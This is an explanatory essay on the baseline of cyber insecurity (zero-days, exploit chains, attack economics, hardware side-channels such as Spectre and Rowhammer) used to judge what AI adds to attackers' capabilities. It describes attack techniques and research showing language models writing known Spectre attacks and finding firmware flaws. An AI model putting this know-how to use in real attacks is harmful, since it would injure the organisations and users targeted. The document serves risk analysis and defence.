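# Side-channels, supply-chain attacks, exploit brokers and credential leaks as a baseline for judging AI cyber risk

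## What is the security baseline, and why compare AI with it?

Cybersecurity is the work of keeping people out of computers, networks and data they have no permission to use. It has never fully succeeded. Governments, criminals and teenagers broke into computers for decades before any AI system could help them. The security baseline is the kind and amount of cyber harm to expect without the AI capability under evaluation.

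Five long-standing kinds of insecurity give a fair picture of the security baseline. A side-channel leaks information through a physical or timing effect of a computation, such as how long a chip takes to answer, rather than through its intended output. A zero-click attack succeeds without any action by the victim. A supply-chain attack reaches victims through software, updates or services they trust. Exploit brokers buy and resell working methods of attack from the people who find them. Passwords leak in enormous numbers, many of them through infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, login cookies and keys from an infected machine.

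AI systems have become good at some of the same work. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of US experts, describes recent systems as substantially better than earlier ones at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. It predicts that attackers will gain more than defenders in the near term, though defenders may gain more later. How much harm this adds depends on how much harm there already was.

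### The life of one flaw

A programmer might add a feature for resuming interrupted downloads to a program that offices use to share files over the internet, and forget a check. The server then requires a password when a download starts, but not when it resumes, so anyone who words a request in the right way can download files without an account. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The CVE Program's *Terminology*, the glossary of an international effort to catalogue such flaws, includes damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability in its definition, meaning that someone can read, alter or disable something they should not be able to. In this example, the damage is to confidentiality, because people without accounts can read the files.

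For three years nobody notices the missing check. Then a criminal finds it and writes a small program that uses it to copy files from any office running the software. That program is an exploit, a working technique or program that makes use of a vulnerability. Writing a reliable exploit is a separate job from finding the flaw, and it can be harder. The software's maker doesn't know about the flaw and has released no fix, so the vulnerability is a zero-day. The term covers any vulnerability that people attack, or know about privately, before the maker has released a fix, and the "zero" is the number of days the maker has had to deal with it.

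To take over the whole server as well as steal files, the criminal needs a second flaw that lets an outsider run code on the machine, and a third that turns ordinary access into administrator access. An exploit chain is a series of exploits used one after another to get past layers of protection. Phones have many such layers. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, describes several chains that needed three or more vulnerabilities to reach a single goal.

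Some months later, a security researcher who has never heard of the criminal finds the same missing check. Security people call it rediscovery, or a bug collision, when someone independently finds a vulnerability that another party already holds. The researcher tells the maker, and the flaw then follows a fairly standard path. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from a US centre that helps software makers work with the people who find flaws, divides this path into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The maker confirms that the flaw is real, ranks it above the other reports in the queue, and writes a patch, a change to the program that restores the check. Fixing a flaw can also require removing a feature entirely, according to NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US government's National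 Vulnerability Database.

The maker then publishes the patch with an advisory that describes the problem. Around the same time, an authorised organisation gives the vulnerability a CVE, an entry with its own identifier in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The identifier lets people be sure that they are discussing the same flaw.

Publication brings a new danger. The vulnerability is now an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known and usually has a fix that many users have not installed. Attackers who could never have found the missing check can read the advisory, and the patch shows them where the mistake was. Neither the researcher nor the maker controls deployment, CERT/CC's last phase, because each office has to install the patch. Some do it that night, some do it next spring, and a few have forgotten that they run the program, so the last theft through the missing check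 may come years after the fix.

Something close to the first half of this story happened in 2025 to customers of Oracle's E-Business Suite, which large organisations use to run their finances and operations. Charrier and colleagues report that attackers were exploiting the software by August 9, weeks before a patch existed, and that there was suspicious activity from July 10. In late September, extortionists emailed executives at many organisations, claiming to have stolen the companies' data. It is unclear from Google's account whether the attackers used one vulnerability or two.

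Counts of zero-days are also incomplete. Charrier and colleagues count only flaws exploited in the wild, meaning in real attacks, and only if someone detected the attack. A flaw that an intelligence service has found and is saving for later isn't counted and has no CVE.

### Who attacks

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) uses a list of attackers from the Canadian government: states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists (who attack for a political or social cause), thrill seekers and insiders. The list omits spyware vendors, which are important to the exploit trade and to attacks on phones.

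States have the most advanced and most secretive capabilities. They employ large teams and run networks that let them deny an attack was theirs. They can also be patient. A state that found the missing check might use it against three carefully chosen offices over five years, and the maker might never learn of the flaw.

Spyware firms sell phone surveillance as a product, chiefly to governments that could not build it themselves. In 2025, Charrier and colleagues for the first time attributed more zero-days to these firms and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. These sales give more people access to zero-days, since a buyer needs money but almost no technical skill.

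Organised criminals want money, and their best-known method is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Lohn notes that some criminal groups are large and skilled, that many operate from countries that shield them, and that a few include state hackers earning extra money. They sometimes use zero-days, but a criminal with an old exploit and a long list of unpatched machines has little reason to pay for a new one.

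Casual hackers, whom Lohn calls thrill seekers, attack out of curiosity or for fun. Most have little skill and rely on tools that others have published, so they can't exploit the missing check until somebody releases an exploit for it.

AI need not help all of these people equally. It may mostly make a state's experts faster, while a good enough AI system might stand in for the expert a casual hacker doesn't have. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes AI companies' safety thresholds because they often don't specify whether the person using the model against a well-defended target is a novice or a professional. Without that detail, it is hard to estimate harm from a statement that a model "can automate attacks".

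### Baseline and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that the AI capability adds to the baseline. Suppose that thieves would rob 1,000 offices a year by exploiting the missing check without AI, and 1,200 with it. The baseline is 1,000, the marginal risk is 200, and the absolute risk, which is the total the offices face, is 1,200. Estimating these figures for the real world is a separate research problem.

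The meaning of "without AI" is less obvious. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines for judging a new model: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts the choices into pre-AI baselines, which leave out modern AI (for instance, by assuming only the technology of 2023), and post-AI baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available.

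A post-AI baseline shifts with each new model. If each of ten successive models adds 3% to the harm possible with the previous one, each assessment will show only a small increase, but the total will have risen by about a third. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this shifting baseline with the stable one most older safety-critical industries use to judge risk. A post-AI baseline is useful when a company is deciding whether to release one more model and wants to know what that model changes, but it cannot show what AI as a whole has done to security.

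For that question, the pre-AI baseline is the right one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a baseline of this kind, in which attackers either make no significant use of AI or gain no benefit from it. But nobody can observe such a world any more, because attackers in 2026 do use AI. An estimate of the baseline therefore has to combine older records with a guess about how attacks would have changed without AI, since they probably would not have stayed the same.

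### Two ways to get the comparison wrong

It is easy to blame AI for harm that was already common. Before ChatGPT existed, attackers were already exploiting vulnerabilities on the day that software makers announced them. *CISA Tells US Agencies to Fix Security Bugs* (2026) reprints a 2021 passage in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that, of the vulnerabilities attackers were exploiting, 42% were exploited on the day of disclosure. In 2026, the same kind of attack looks like the work of AI. The mistake is harder to spot when AI did play a part. If a criminal has a chatbot write a fraudulent email that would have gone out anyway, the marginal risk from AI is close to zero.

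People make the opposite mistake when they dismiss AI's contribution because hackers were already causing the same harm. The harm usually does predate AI, but AI can still add a lot to it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which treats cyberattacks as a baseline risk that AI makes worse, points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Cybercrime is common, like heart attacks, so even a modest percentage increase can mean a great many more victims.

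There is also some direct evidence against dismissing AI cyber risk. In May 2026 Google reported that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented that. Attackers use dozens of zero-days a year, so one exploit is weak evidence about AI's effect on the total, and this attacker might have managed without AI. Still, it is evidence that real attackers use AI to develop exploits. Better measurement would help to settle such arguments, but the National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating what AI adds to cyber capabilities.

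### Six assumptions

People have put up with a lot of insecurity because they assumed, often without saying so, that certain attacks would take too much effort to become common. All of these attacks are possible, and some have happened, but they have required more time, skill or attention than most attackers could spare. AI could matter a lot here because it might make all three easy to obtain.

1. Side-channels take too much work for ordinary attackers. Recovering a secret from a chip's timing or power use has called for specialist knowledge, and a thief who wants money has easier ways to get it.
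2. Attackers reserve zero-click attacks for a few targets. The exploit chains are expensive, and each use risks giving the chain away to someone who will get it fixed.
3. Faking a trusted contributor takes years. Volunteers maintain much of the code that other software depends on. A stranger who wants to slip something harmful into that code must first win their trust, which has meant a long stretch of ordinary, useful work.
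4. Exploits are scarce and stay secret. Charrier and colleagues write that only the best-resourced groups used to have zero-day exploits, and that they held them closely. The same authors see signs that Chinese espionage groups now share exploits more readily among themselves, so this assumption may have been weakening for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.
5. Leaked passwords are too many to work through. Somebody has to find out which ones still work and which of those open anything valuable, and most of the pile goes unread.
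6. Defenders have time to patch.

The last of these was under strain well before AI. In 2021 CISA's *BOD 22-01* set up a catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks and ordered US federal agencies to fix them. The Stack reported at the time that agencies had two weeks to fix flaws from that year and up to six months for older ones. In June 2026 CISA issued a stricter order. CISA (2026) explained that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. The new order gives agencies three days to fix a flaw if the machine is exposed to the internet, attackers already use the flaw, they can automate the attack, and success gives them total control. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), agencies have until December 7, 2026 to adopt that timetable.

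Actual patching is much slower. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that, according to figures CISA officials took from Verizon's annual data breach report, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA hopes to free up effort by letting agencies postpone less urgent fixes. At one large agency, just 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day rule, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Quick patching cannot be what keeps most organisations safe if a typical fix takes 43 days and attackers often start on the first day.

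## Why are most insecure computers left alone?

Most organisations patch slowly and most people neglect their own computers, yet serious break-ins are fairly rare. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011, collected in Schneier, 2013) tries to explain why. It cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 14% had never changed their banking password. Estimates from the same period suggest that fewer than 5% of users lost control of an account each year.

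Most UK businesses still lack some basic security controls, but few report any cyber crime other than phishing. According to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a UK government study, only 24% of businesses had technical controls in all five areas of the government's basic security standard. Over a year, 38% experienced phishing, which is the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money. Only 3% were victims of a cyber crime other than phishing, and 1% reported ransomware. The survey misses attacks that nobody noticed, so the true figures are probably higher. For individuals, the ONS, the UK's statistics office, estimates 817,000 computer misuse incidents in England and Wales in the year to June 2026, or about one for every sixty people aged 16 and over. That is 23% more than the year before, but less than half the level of 2017.

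### Attacking a crowd

Security is only as strong as its weakest link when one determined attacker faces one target, because the attacker can keep trying until something works. Attackers can't do this to everyone at once. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that even if there were two million cybercriminals, two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one.

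So most thieves attack a crowd. Florêncio and Herley model a thief who wants only money and who tries one method on a large number of users, N. He makes a profit if

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) > C(N)

Here p is the chance that a particular user falls for the attack, G is what the thief can take from that user, s is the chance that a bank or other service blocks the theft anyway, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N users. The thief pays to attack every user, including those he gets nothing from, so an attack can work on thousands of people and still lose money.

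Their best example is a person who uses a dog's name as a banking password. Suppose that 1% of people do this, and that a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. A thief then gets into one account for every million people he attacks. If the account holds $100, he earns a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. Because the trick is obvious, perhaps 100 thieves try it and reach the same account, which cuts their average to a ten-thousandth of a cent. The account is very easy to rob, but finding it costs more than the robbery brings in.

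Careful people therefore protect careless ones. If nearly everyone resists a certain attack, thieves give it up, and the few who would have fallen for it are left alone. Even if everyone is careless, they can still be safe if they are careless in different ways, because no single method then catches enough people to be profitable.

A sensible thief would skip careful users if he could identify them. Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the thief needs one attack in 20 to succeed, he needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. Even after decades of research, a mammogram is only about 14 times as likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer as for one without it. The thief also has to find many victims before he can learn what distinguishes them.

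Some attacks avoid this problem because they are scalable, by which Herley means that their cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. A spammer can send a million more emails for very little money. Attacks that take work on each victim, such as reading up on someone before writing to them, are not scalable, so thieves who use them need victims who are worth much more than average. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, adds that the wealth must be visible from outside and concentrated in a few people.

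### "Secure by apathy"

Manheim argues in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* that an unpatched email server or an internet-connected alarm clock is usually fine because nobody is trying to break into it and there are richer or easier targets elsewhere. He calls this being "secure by apathy". It costs nothing and has worked fairly well, but the owner can't control it and gets no warning when it stops working.

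Manheim expects attackers to stop leaving most insecure computers alone, because cheap language models will let them automate the attacks. He thinks even a success rate of a couple of percent could overwhelm the people who respond to attacks. Like the National Academies, he expects attackers to benefit before defenders do.

Manheim doesn't estimate how many ignored devices would become worth attacking, and a lot depends on that number. One of his examples is a hacked fridge, which has nothing on it to steal but shares a home network with laptops and phones. He worries that an attacker could use the fridge to reach them. But the attacker would then have to break into a second device and find something on it that he can turn into money, which will be worth the trouble in some homes but not in many others.

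### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a target is worth $200 to a thief and an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, so each attempt earns $2 on average. If an attempt costs $20, mostly for a skilled person's time, the thief loses $18 each time and soon stops. If it costs $0.50, he makes $1.50. Over 10,000 attempts he would rob about 100 victims in either case, but he would lose $180,000 at $20 per attempt and make $15,000 at $0.50.

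The targets are exactly as secure in both cases. What protected them was the cost of an attempt, and the protection disappears once that cost falls below $2. Other changes to the same example give different results:

| Invented case | Average takings per attempt | Cost per attempt | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2.00 | $20.00 | −$18.00 |
| Attempts become cheap | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
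| Attempts stay expensive, success rises to 5% | $10.00 | $20.00 | −$10.00 |
| The same, and each victim yields $1,000 | $50.00 | $20.00 | $30.00 |
| Cheap attempts, but the thief can cash out only one success in ten | $0.20 | $0.50 | −$0.30 |
| Cheap attempts, but four thieves split each victim | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.00 |

The table leaves out the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which the thief pays once however many people he attacks. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus this cost. Suppose the exploit costs $30,000 and each attempt then makes $1.50. The thief needs 20,000 targets to break even, so he will ignore a program with 5,000 users. If the exploit costs $3,000, he needs only 2,000 targets, and the same program is worth attacking.

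### What AI could change

Human attackers have mostly gone after popular software because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. They argue that language models could make obscure software worth attacking, because models can already find simple flaws in it. How far the cost of an attack has fallen still has to be measured, but their argument holds even if AI can't beat the best human hackers, as long as it can do mediocre work at a low price.

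The AI also doesn't have to be reliable, because a thief can tolerate a failure rate that a hospital or an airline couldn't. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the thief loses about 10% of the value.

AI could also raise the success rate of attacks. A fraudulent email researched and written for one person may work far more often than one addressed to "Dear customer". Herley classed personalized emails as non-scalable because somebody had to do the research, but they may become scalable if a language model does it. The same goes for guessing a password that is the name of the victim's dog. People who are careless in different ways have been safe partly because no thief would study each of them separately, but a thief with a cheap model might.

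An attacker's profit also depends on how much each victim pays. Ransomware attacks every victim in the same way, and some don't care because they have backups. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a model could instead search a person's messages and photographs for whatever that person would pay most to keep private. They argue that attackers have so far had to choose between reaching many people and putting real effort into a few, and that AI may let them do both.

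AI might help thieves choose their targets. Herley joked that anyone who could pick out victims accurately enough to profit from certain rare attacks should consider leaving crime for a career in machine learning. Thieves can now rent machine learning, but a model can only distinguish good targets from bad ones if they differ in some way that is visible from outside.

### What AI may not change

Florêncio and Herley argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011) that the hard part of stealing from a bank account is getting the money out, because banks can reverse most online transfers once someone reports the fraud. Thieves get around this by using money mules, who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing that they have a real job. Say a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and sends the thief the other $8,100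 by a wire transfer that can't be reversed. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who therefore loses the $8,100 that the thief keeps.

Mules are scarce, and each can be used for only one or two transfers. The same paper cites a 2010 estimate by the technology company Cisco that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule. It also cites a case in which someone asked $500 for logins to accounts holding $10 million. Nobody would sell at that price if emptying the accounts were easy. AI that steals ten times as many passwords would therefore add to a supply that thieves already can't use up. It might help recruit mules, since that takes persuasion, but it won't stop banks from freezing the mules' accounts.

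This limit is weaker than it was in 2011, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Ransomware victims send the money themselves, usually in cryptocurrency, so the thief doesn't need a mule to get it out of a bank. Carlini and colleagues list the low cost of collecting as one reason for ransomware's popularity. Blackmail would work the same way, which makes their prediction more worrying than one about bank passwords would be.

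Fear of arrest never restrained attackers much. Florêncio and Herley treat the risk of arrest as negligible, so AI can hardly lower it further.

Competition does hold thieves back, but mainly by limiting how much each one earns. An AI tool that makes an attack cheap for one thief probably makes it cheap for his rivals, and new thieves keep arriving until the attack pays no better than their other options. Banks and software makers also work harder to stop attacks that have become common. Lower earnings per thief do little to help victims, because more thieves make more attempts, and a victim whose account is emptied loses the same amount whether one thief takes the money or several share it.

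### Who was attacked anyway

The economic argument predicts that scalable attacks will reach nearly everyone, and they do reach many people. Besides the phishing in the UK survey, they include denial-of-service attacks, which disrupt a service, often by flooding it with traffic. SDSC's *A Third of the Internet is Under Attack* (2017) reports that over two years, denial-of-service attacks hit about a third of the IPv4 address space, the main pool of internet addresses at the time.

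It also predicts that richer targets will suffer more. In DSIT's figures, 48% of large businesses were victims of cyber crime in a year, against 17% of the smallest, although large firms have better security on average. Large firms also have more staff to receive phishing emails and more people whose job is to notice attacks, which may explain part of the gap.

Florêncio and Herley's work on stolen passwords dealt mainly with US consumers, whom banks refund. *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports that the security journalist Brian Krebs objected that the main victims of stolen bank logins were the owners of small and medium-sized businesses, who have to bear the loss. Florêncio and Herley's own examples tend to support him. Thieves took $801,495 from Hillary Machinery, and even after the banks recovered $600,000, about $200,000 was still missing.

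Their scepticism about reused passwords has held up less well. They estimated that a thief with 1,000 stolen Facebook passwords would have a one in ten chance of getting into a single bank account, and concluded that reuse was hard to exploit for profit. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues cited credential stuffing (trying leaked logins on other sites) as a standard example of a mass attack. The estimate for bank accounts may have been right, but thieves seem to have found other accounts worth breaking into.

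### Attackers who don't want money

Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that their model doesn't cover attackers who are motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, or who are after one particular person. It doesn't cover state spies either. A spy who breaks into a diplomat's email only needs to read it. He doesn't need a money mule or a buyer, and he doesn't have to make a profit on the average diplomat, so the diplomat is only as secure as the weakest link in his defenses.

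Ordinary crime can also do harm without making a profit. Hackers once spent several hours breaking into the accounts of the journalist Mat Honan and wiped several of his devices. Herley uses the case to show how hard it is to make money from such access. He is probably right that the hackers could not have made much money, but Honan still lost his data. Criminals who overestimate their chances of making money can do damage even if they eventually go broke.

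Cashing out and competition don't hold state attackers back, so AI could mainly give them more skill and time. Even a large spy agency has a limited number of skilled people and has to decide whom to leave alone. If AI takes over some of their work, the agency can attack lower-priority targets. Carlini and colleagues expected the language models of 2025 to give states little extra help, arguing that states already have all the resources they could need, but this seems to overlook the limit on skilled staff.

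## What do hardware side-channels leak, and who uses them?

An attacker can sometimes work out a password or an encryption key by measuring a computer's side-channels, such as its timing, its power use or the traces it leaves in memory shared between programs. This can work even if the program that handles the secret has no bugs.

### Timing and power

A door lock that checks a four-digit code one digit at a time, and stops at the first wrong digit, takes slightly longer to reject a code if its first digit is right. Someone who can time the rejections precisely enough can find the digits one by one in at most 40 tries, even though there are 10,000 possible codes.

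The cryptographer Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that a similar method could break real encryption. Software of the time often did extra work for some parts of a secret key, so an attacker could reconstruct the key by timing many operations and comparing the results, without seeing inside the machine. The main remedy is to write programs that take the same time whatever the secret is. This makes them a bit slower, since the quick cases have to take as long as the slow ones.

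In 1999 Kocher and two colleagues did the same with power use. A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it is processing, so someone with measuring equipment and physical access to a smart card could extract its key by recording its power use over many operations. Makers can design new cards that hide the pattern, but this doesn't protect cards already in use.

Power-saving features can leak information through timing, too. Chips switch off parts they aren't using, and those parts take a moment to turn back on. Researchers at NC State (2025) used this delay in an attack called GATEBLEED, in which a program with no special permissions monitors the part of a chip that runs AI models. The attack can reveal whether particular data was in a model's training set. According to ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data*, a reliable fix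 could be years away.

### Shared caches and speculative execution

A cache is a small, fast memory where a processor keeps data it has used recently. Programs running on the same chip often share one. If an attacker's program finds its own data slow to fetch, the attacker can infer that another program has pushed that data out of the cache, and so learn something about what that program is doing. *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) dates the first demonstrations of one such attack to 2006. The attacker needs to run code on the victim's chip but doesn't need physical access to it, so these attacks matter a great deal to cloud companies, whose customers share machines.

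Speculative execution made the problem much worse. When a program reaches a decision, such as whether a user may see a file, the processor guesses the answer and carries on, then discards the results if the guess was wrong. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) explains that discarding the results doesn't clean the cache. Data that the program should never have touched can leave traces there, which an attacker can find by timing.

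Two attacks published in 2018 used this. Spectre manipulated the processor's guesses so that a victim program briefly handled its own secrets in a way that left traces. Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory belonging to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Hunting speculative information leaks with Revizor* notes that the two flaws affect the vast majority of processors in use, and that Spectre went undetected for years. Software updates blocked the known attacks but slowed processors somewhat, and later chips had partial fixes built in. The encyclopedia article *Transient execution CPU vulnerability* reports that one fix in 2022 slowed Intel chips by up to 39% and AMD chips by up to 14%.

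Researchers keep finding new attacks of this kind. In 2025 a team at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that starts from a virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer that cloud customers rent. It read disk encryption keys from the server hosting the virtual machine, according to the team's summary, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering (2025). In 2026 two MIT researchers, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan, got around existing Spectre defences by interrupting the processor at a vulnerable moment. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack*, a running list of such work, reports that their program found and read a Linux machine's scrambled passwords in five of ten attempts. It also covers an attack on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' code on shared machines, in which the researchers stole a login token they had planted, 360 times as fast as a 2021 attack.

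All three attacks are slow by the standards of ordinary data theft:

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | Bytes per second | Time to read a 32-byte key | Time to read a gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMScape | A rented virtual machine on the server | 32 | 1 second | 1 year |
| Interrupt injection | An ordinary program on the machine | 5.47 | 6 seconds | 6 years |
| Cloudflare Workers | A program on the same shared machine | 1.5 | 21 seconds | 21 years |

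The last two columns show size divided by speed, assuming the attacker already knows where the secret is. A customer database would take too long to steal this way, but an attacker could steal a single key that unlocks one.

The fixes for these attacks caused fairly little disruption. The VMScape team found a defence that slows systems only slightly in common situations, Linux has a patch for interrupt injection, and Cloudflare says it has blocked the attack on its service. But new attacks keep appearing. In September 2026, Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reported another Spectre attack, this time on software that web browsers use to run code quickly.

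### Rowhammer changes memory

Rowhammer alters data instead of reading it, though people often discuss it alongside side-channels. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in closely packed rows. If a program accesses one row rapidly enough, it can disturb the next row and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. An attacker who flips the right bit might corrupt a file or gain control of the machine. As with cache attacks, the attacker needs to run code on the hardware.

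In 2014, researchers described Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in ordinary computer memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended it to the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor (GPU) also used to run AI models. The attack flipped bits to make AI models less accurate, and later teams used the same kind of attack to take over the whole system.

NVIDIA's main recommended defence is error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors. It slows AI work on that card by up to about 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. *GPUThor* (September 2026) reported up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks, enough to defeat error correction.

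### Attacks on the server itself

Cloud companies sell a service called confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory so that even the company running the server can't read it. In 2025 two groups broke this protection by inserting a small circuit board between the memory and the rest of the machine.

The first attack, Battering RAM, uses a board that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers built it. It works on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 and has extracted encryption keys from both Intel and AMD systems, using equipment that costs under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes, but the attacker must also have taken over the server's operating system kernel.

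AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). This is reasonable if the concern is a stranger on the internet, but less reassuring for a customer who bought confidential computing because he doesn't trust the cloud company, whose employees can open the server.

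Mior and Skyfall, two further attacks on AMD's version, came out in November 2026. Both require the attacker to control the software that runs the server's virtual machines. AMD has treated these as flaws to fix, though The Hacker News reports that server makers were due to receive some of the firmware (the software built into a device) only in November and December.

### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

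Some side-channels don't require any access to the victim's hardware. A chatbot's answer travels over the internet in encrypted pieces as the chatbot writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft trained programs to guess a conversation's topic from these patterns and tested them on 28 language models.

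For many of the models, an eavesdropper could identify 5 to 20% of the conversations on a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, without any false alarms. If 100 out of a million conversations were about money laundering, the eavesdropper would find 5 to 20 of them. An internet provider or a government that can watch network traffic might find that useful. Three defences, including random padding, each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

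### Who has used these attacks?

Spies have long used physical leaks. In his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987), the former MI5 officer Peter Wright describes how the British service used a hidden microphone in 1956 to listen as Egyptian embassy staff set their cipher machine. The clicks helped codebreakers work out the settings.

Public evidence about modern chip attacks is much thinner. In 2021 the researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre exploits on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, but they seem to have come from a commercial security-testing tool. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the 2026 attack against its service over the previous three years. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes three other speculative-execution flaws and notes that, as of November 12, none was in CISA's catalogue of exploited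 vulnerabilities.

This doesn't prove that nobody uses side-channels. Ransomware victims know they've been attacked, but an attack that only reads memory leaves few traces, and a state with a good one would probably use it on only a few targets. Still, if criminals were using side-channels on a large scale, someone would probably have noticed the stolen accounts and traced them to the cause.

Criminals tend to use the easiest attack available, which is usually not a side-channel. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* notes that many earlier studies of cloud attacks assumed the attacker had already installed malware on the server, in which case "the damage is already done". Similarly, a thief who can run a program on a laptop can usually copy the saved passwords directly, which is much faster than reading memory through a side-channel at five bytes per second. Side-channels make more sense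 when no easier attack works, for instance when a spy agency can rent space on the same server as a well-defended target.

### What AI has done so far

There is little public evidence that a language model has discovered a new side-channel in a finished chip, but AI has done several closely related tasks.

Dipta and colleagues tested whether language models could write working versions of known cache and Spectre attacks. Given reference material based on experts' work, one model succeeded in up to 100% of attempts at a basic Spectre attack, and the researchers produced one working attack in under four minutes for $1.25. In a smaller comparison, a model failed all ten attempts without the material and succeeded in five with it. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may need less help. But all the attacks were already public, so the tests don't show whether a model could have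 discovered that processors leak secrets through speculative execution.

Experts also have to adapt each attack to each chip, which takes a lot of manual work. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to test how processors guess which instructions to run next and how their caches behave, which determine whether Spectre attacks will work. On questions with known answers, the agents were right in 81.3% of attempts on a commercial chip and 83.0% on a simulated one. The agents used GLM-5.3-Flash, which is far from the strongest model available. They automated some of the work that has kept side-channels out of ordinary criminals' reach, though they didn't carry out an attack either.

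AI has found new side-channels in software. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to search the iPhone's operating system for information that an ordinary app can measure without asking permission. They found 39 previously unreported sources. By combining measurements, an app could tell which of 100 other apps the user had open with 98.1% accuracy. The victim would first have to install the spying app. Apple can update the operating system, so these leaks should be easier to close than leaks in a chip.

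In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of hardware-related flaws. They used AI agents to examine roots of trust, the components that check that a computer starts with genuine software. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs, 37 in one project's firmware and 27 across five other targets, including a chip design. Some of the 64 are absent safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with a further ability, such as physical access. The agents could also read the source code, which an outsider attacking an Intel or AMD processor cannot do.

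Chip designs seem to be harder for AI than ordinary software. *SecRTL-Bench* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted 413 flaws in real designs and asked nine models to find, locate and repair them. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 59.83 out of 100. These scores may understate how dangerous the models are, because an attacker doesn't have to repair anything. Claude Opus 5.5 had a detection rate of 91% but repaired only 26% of the flaws, so its overall score was about 20.

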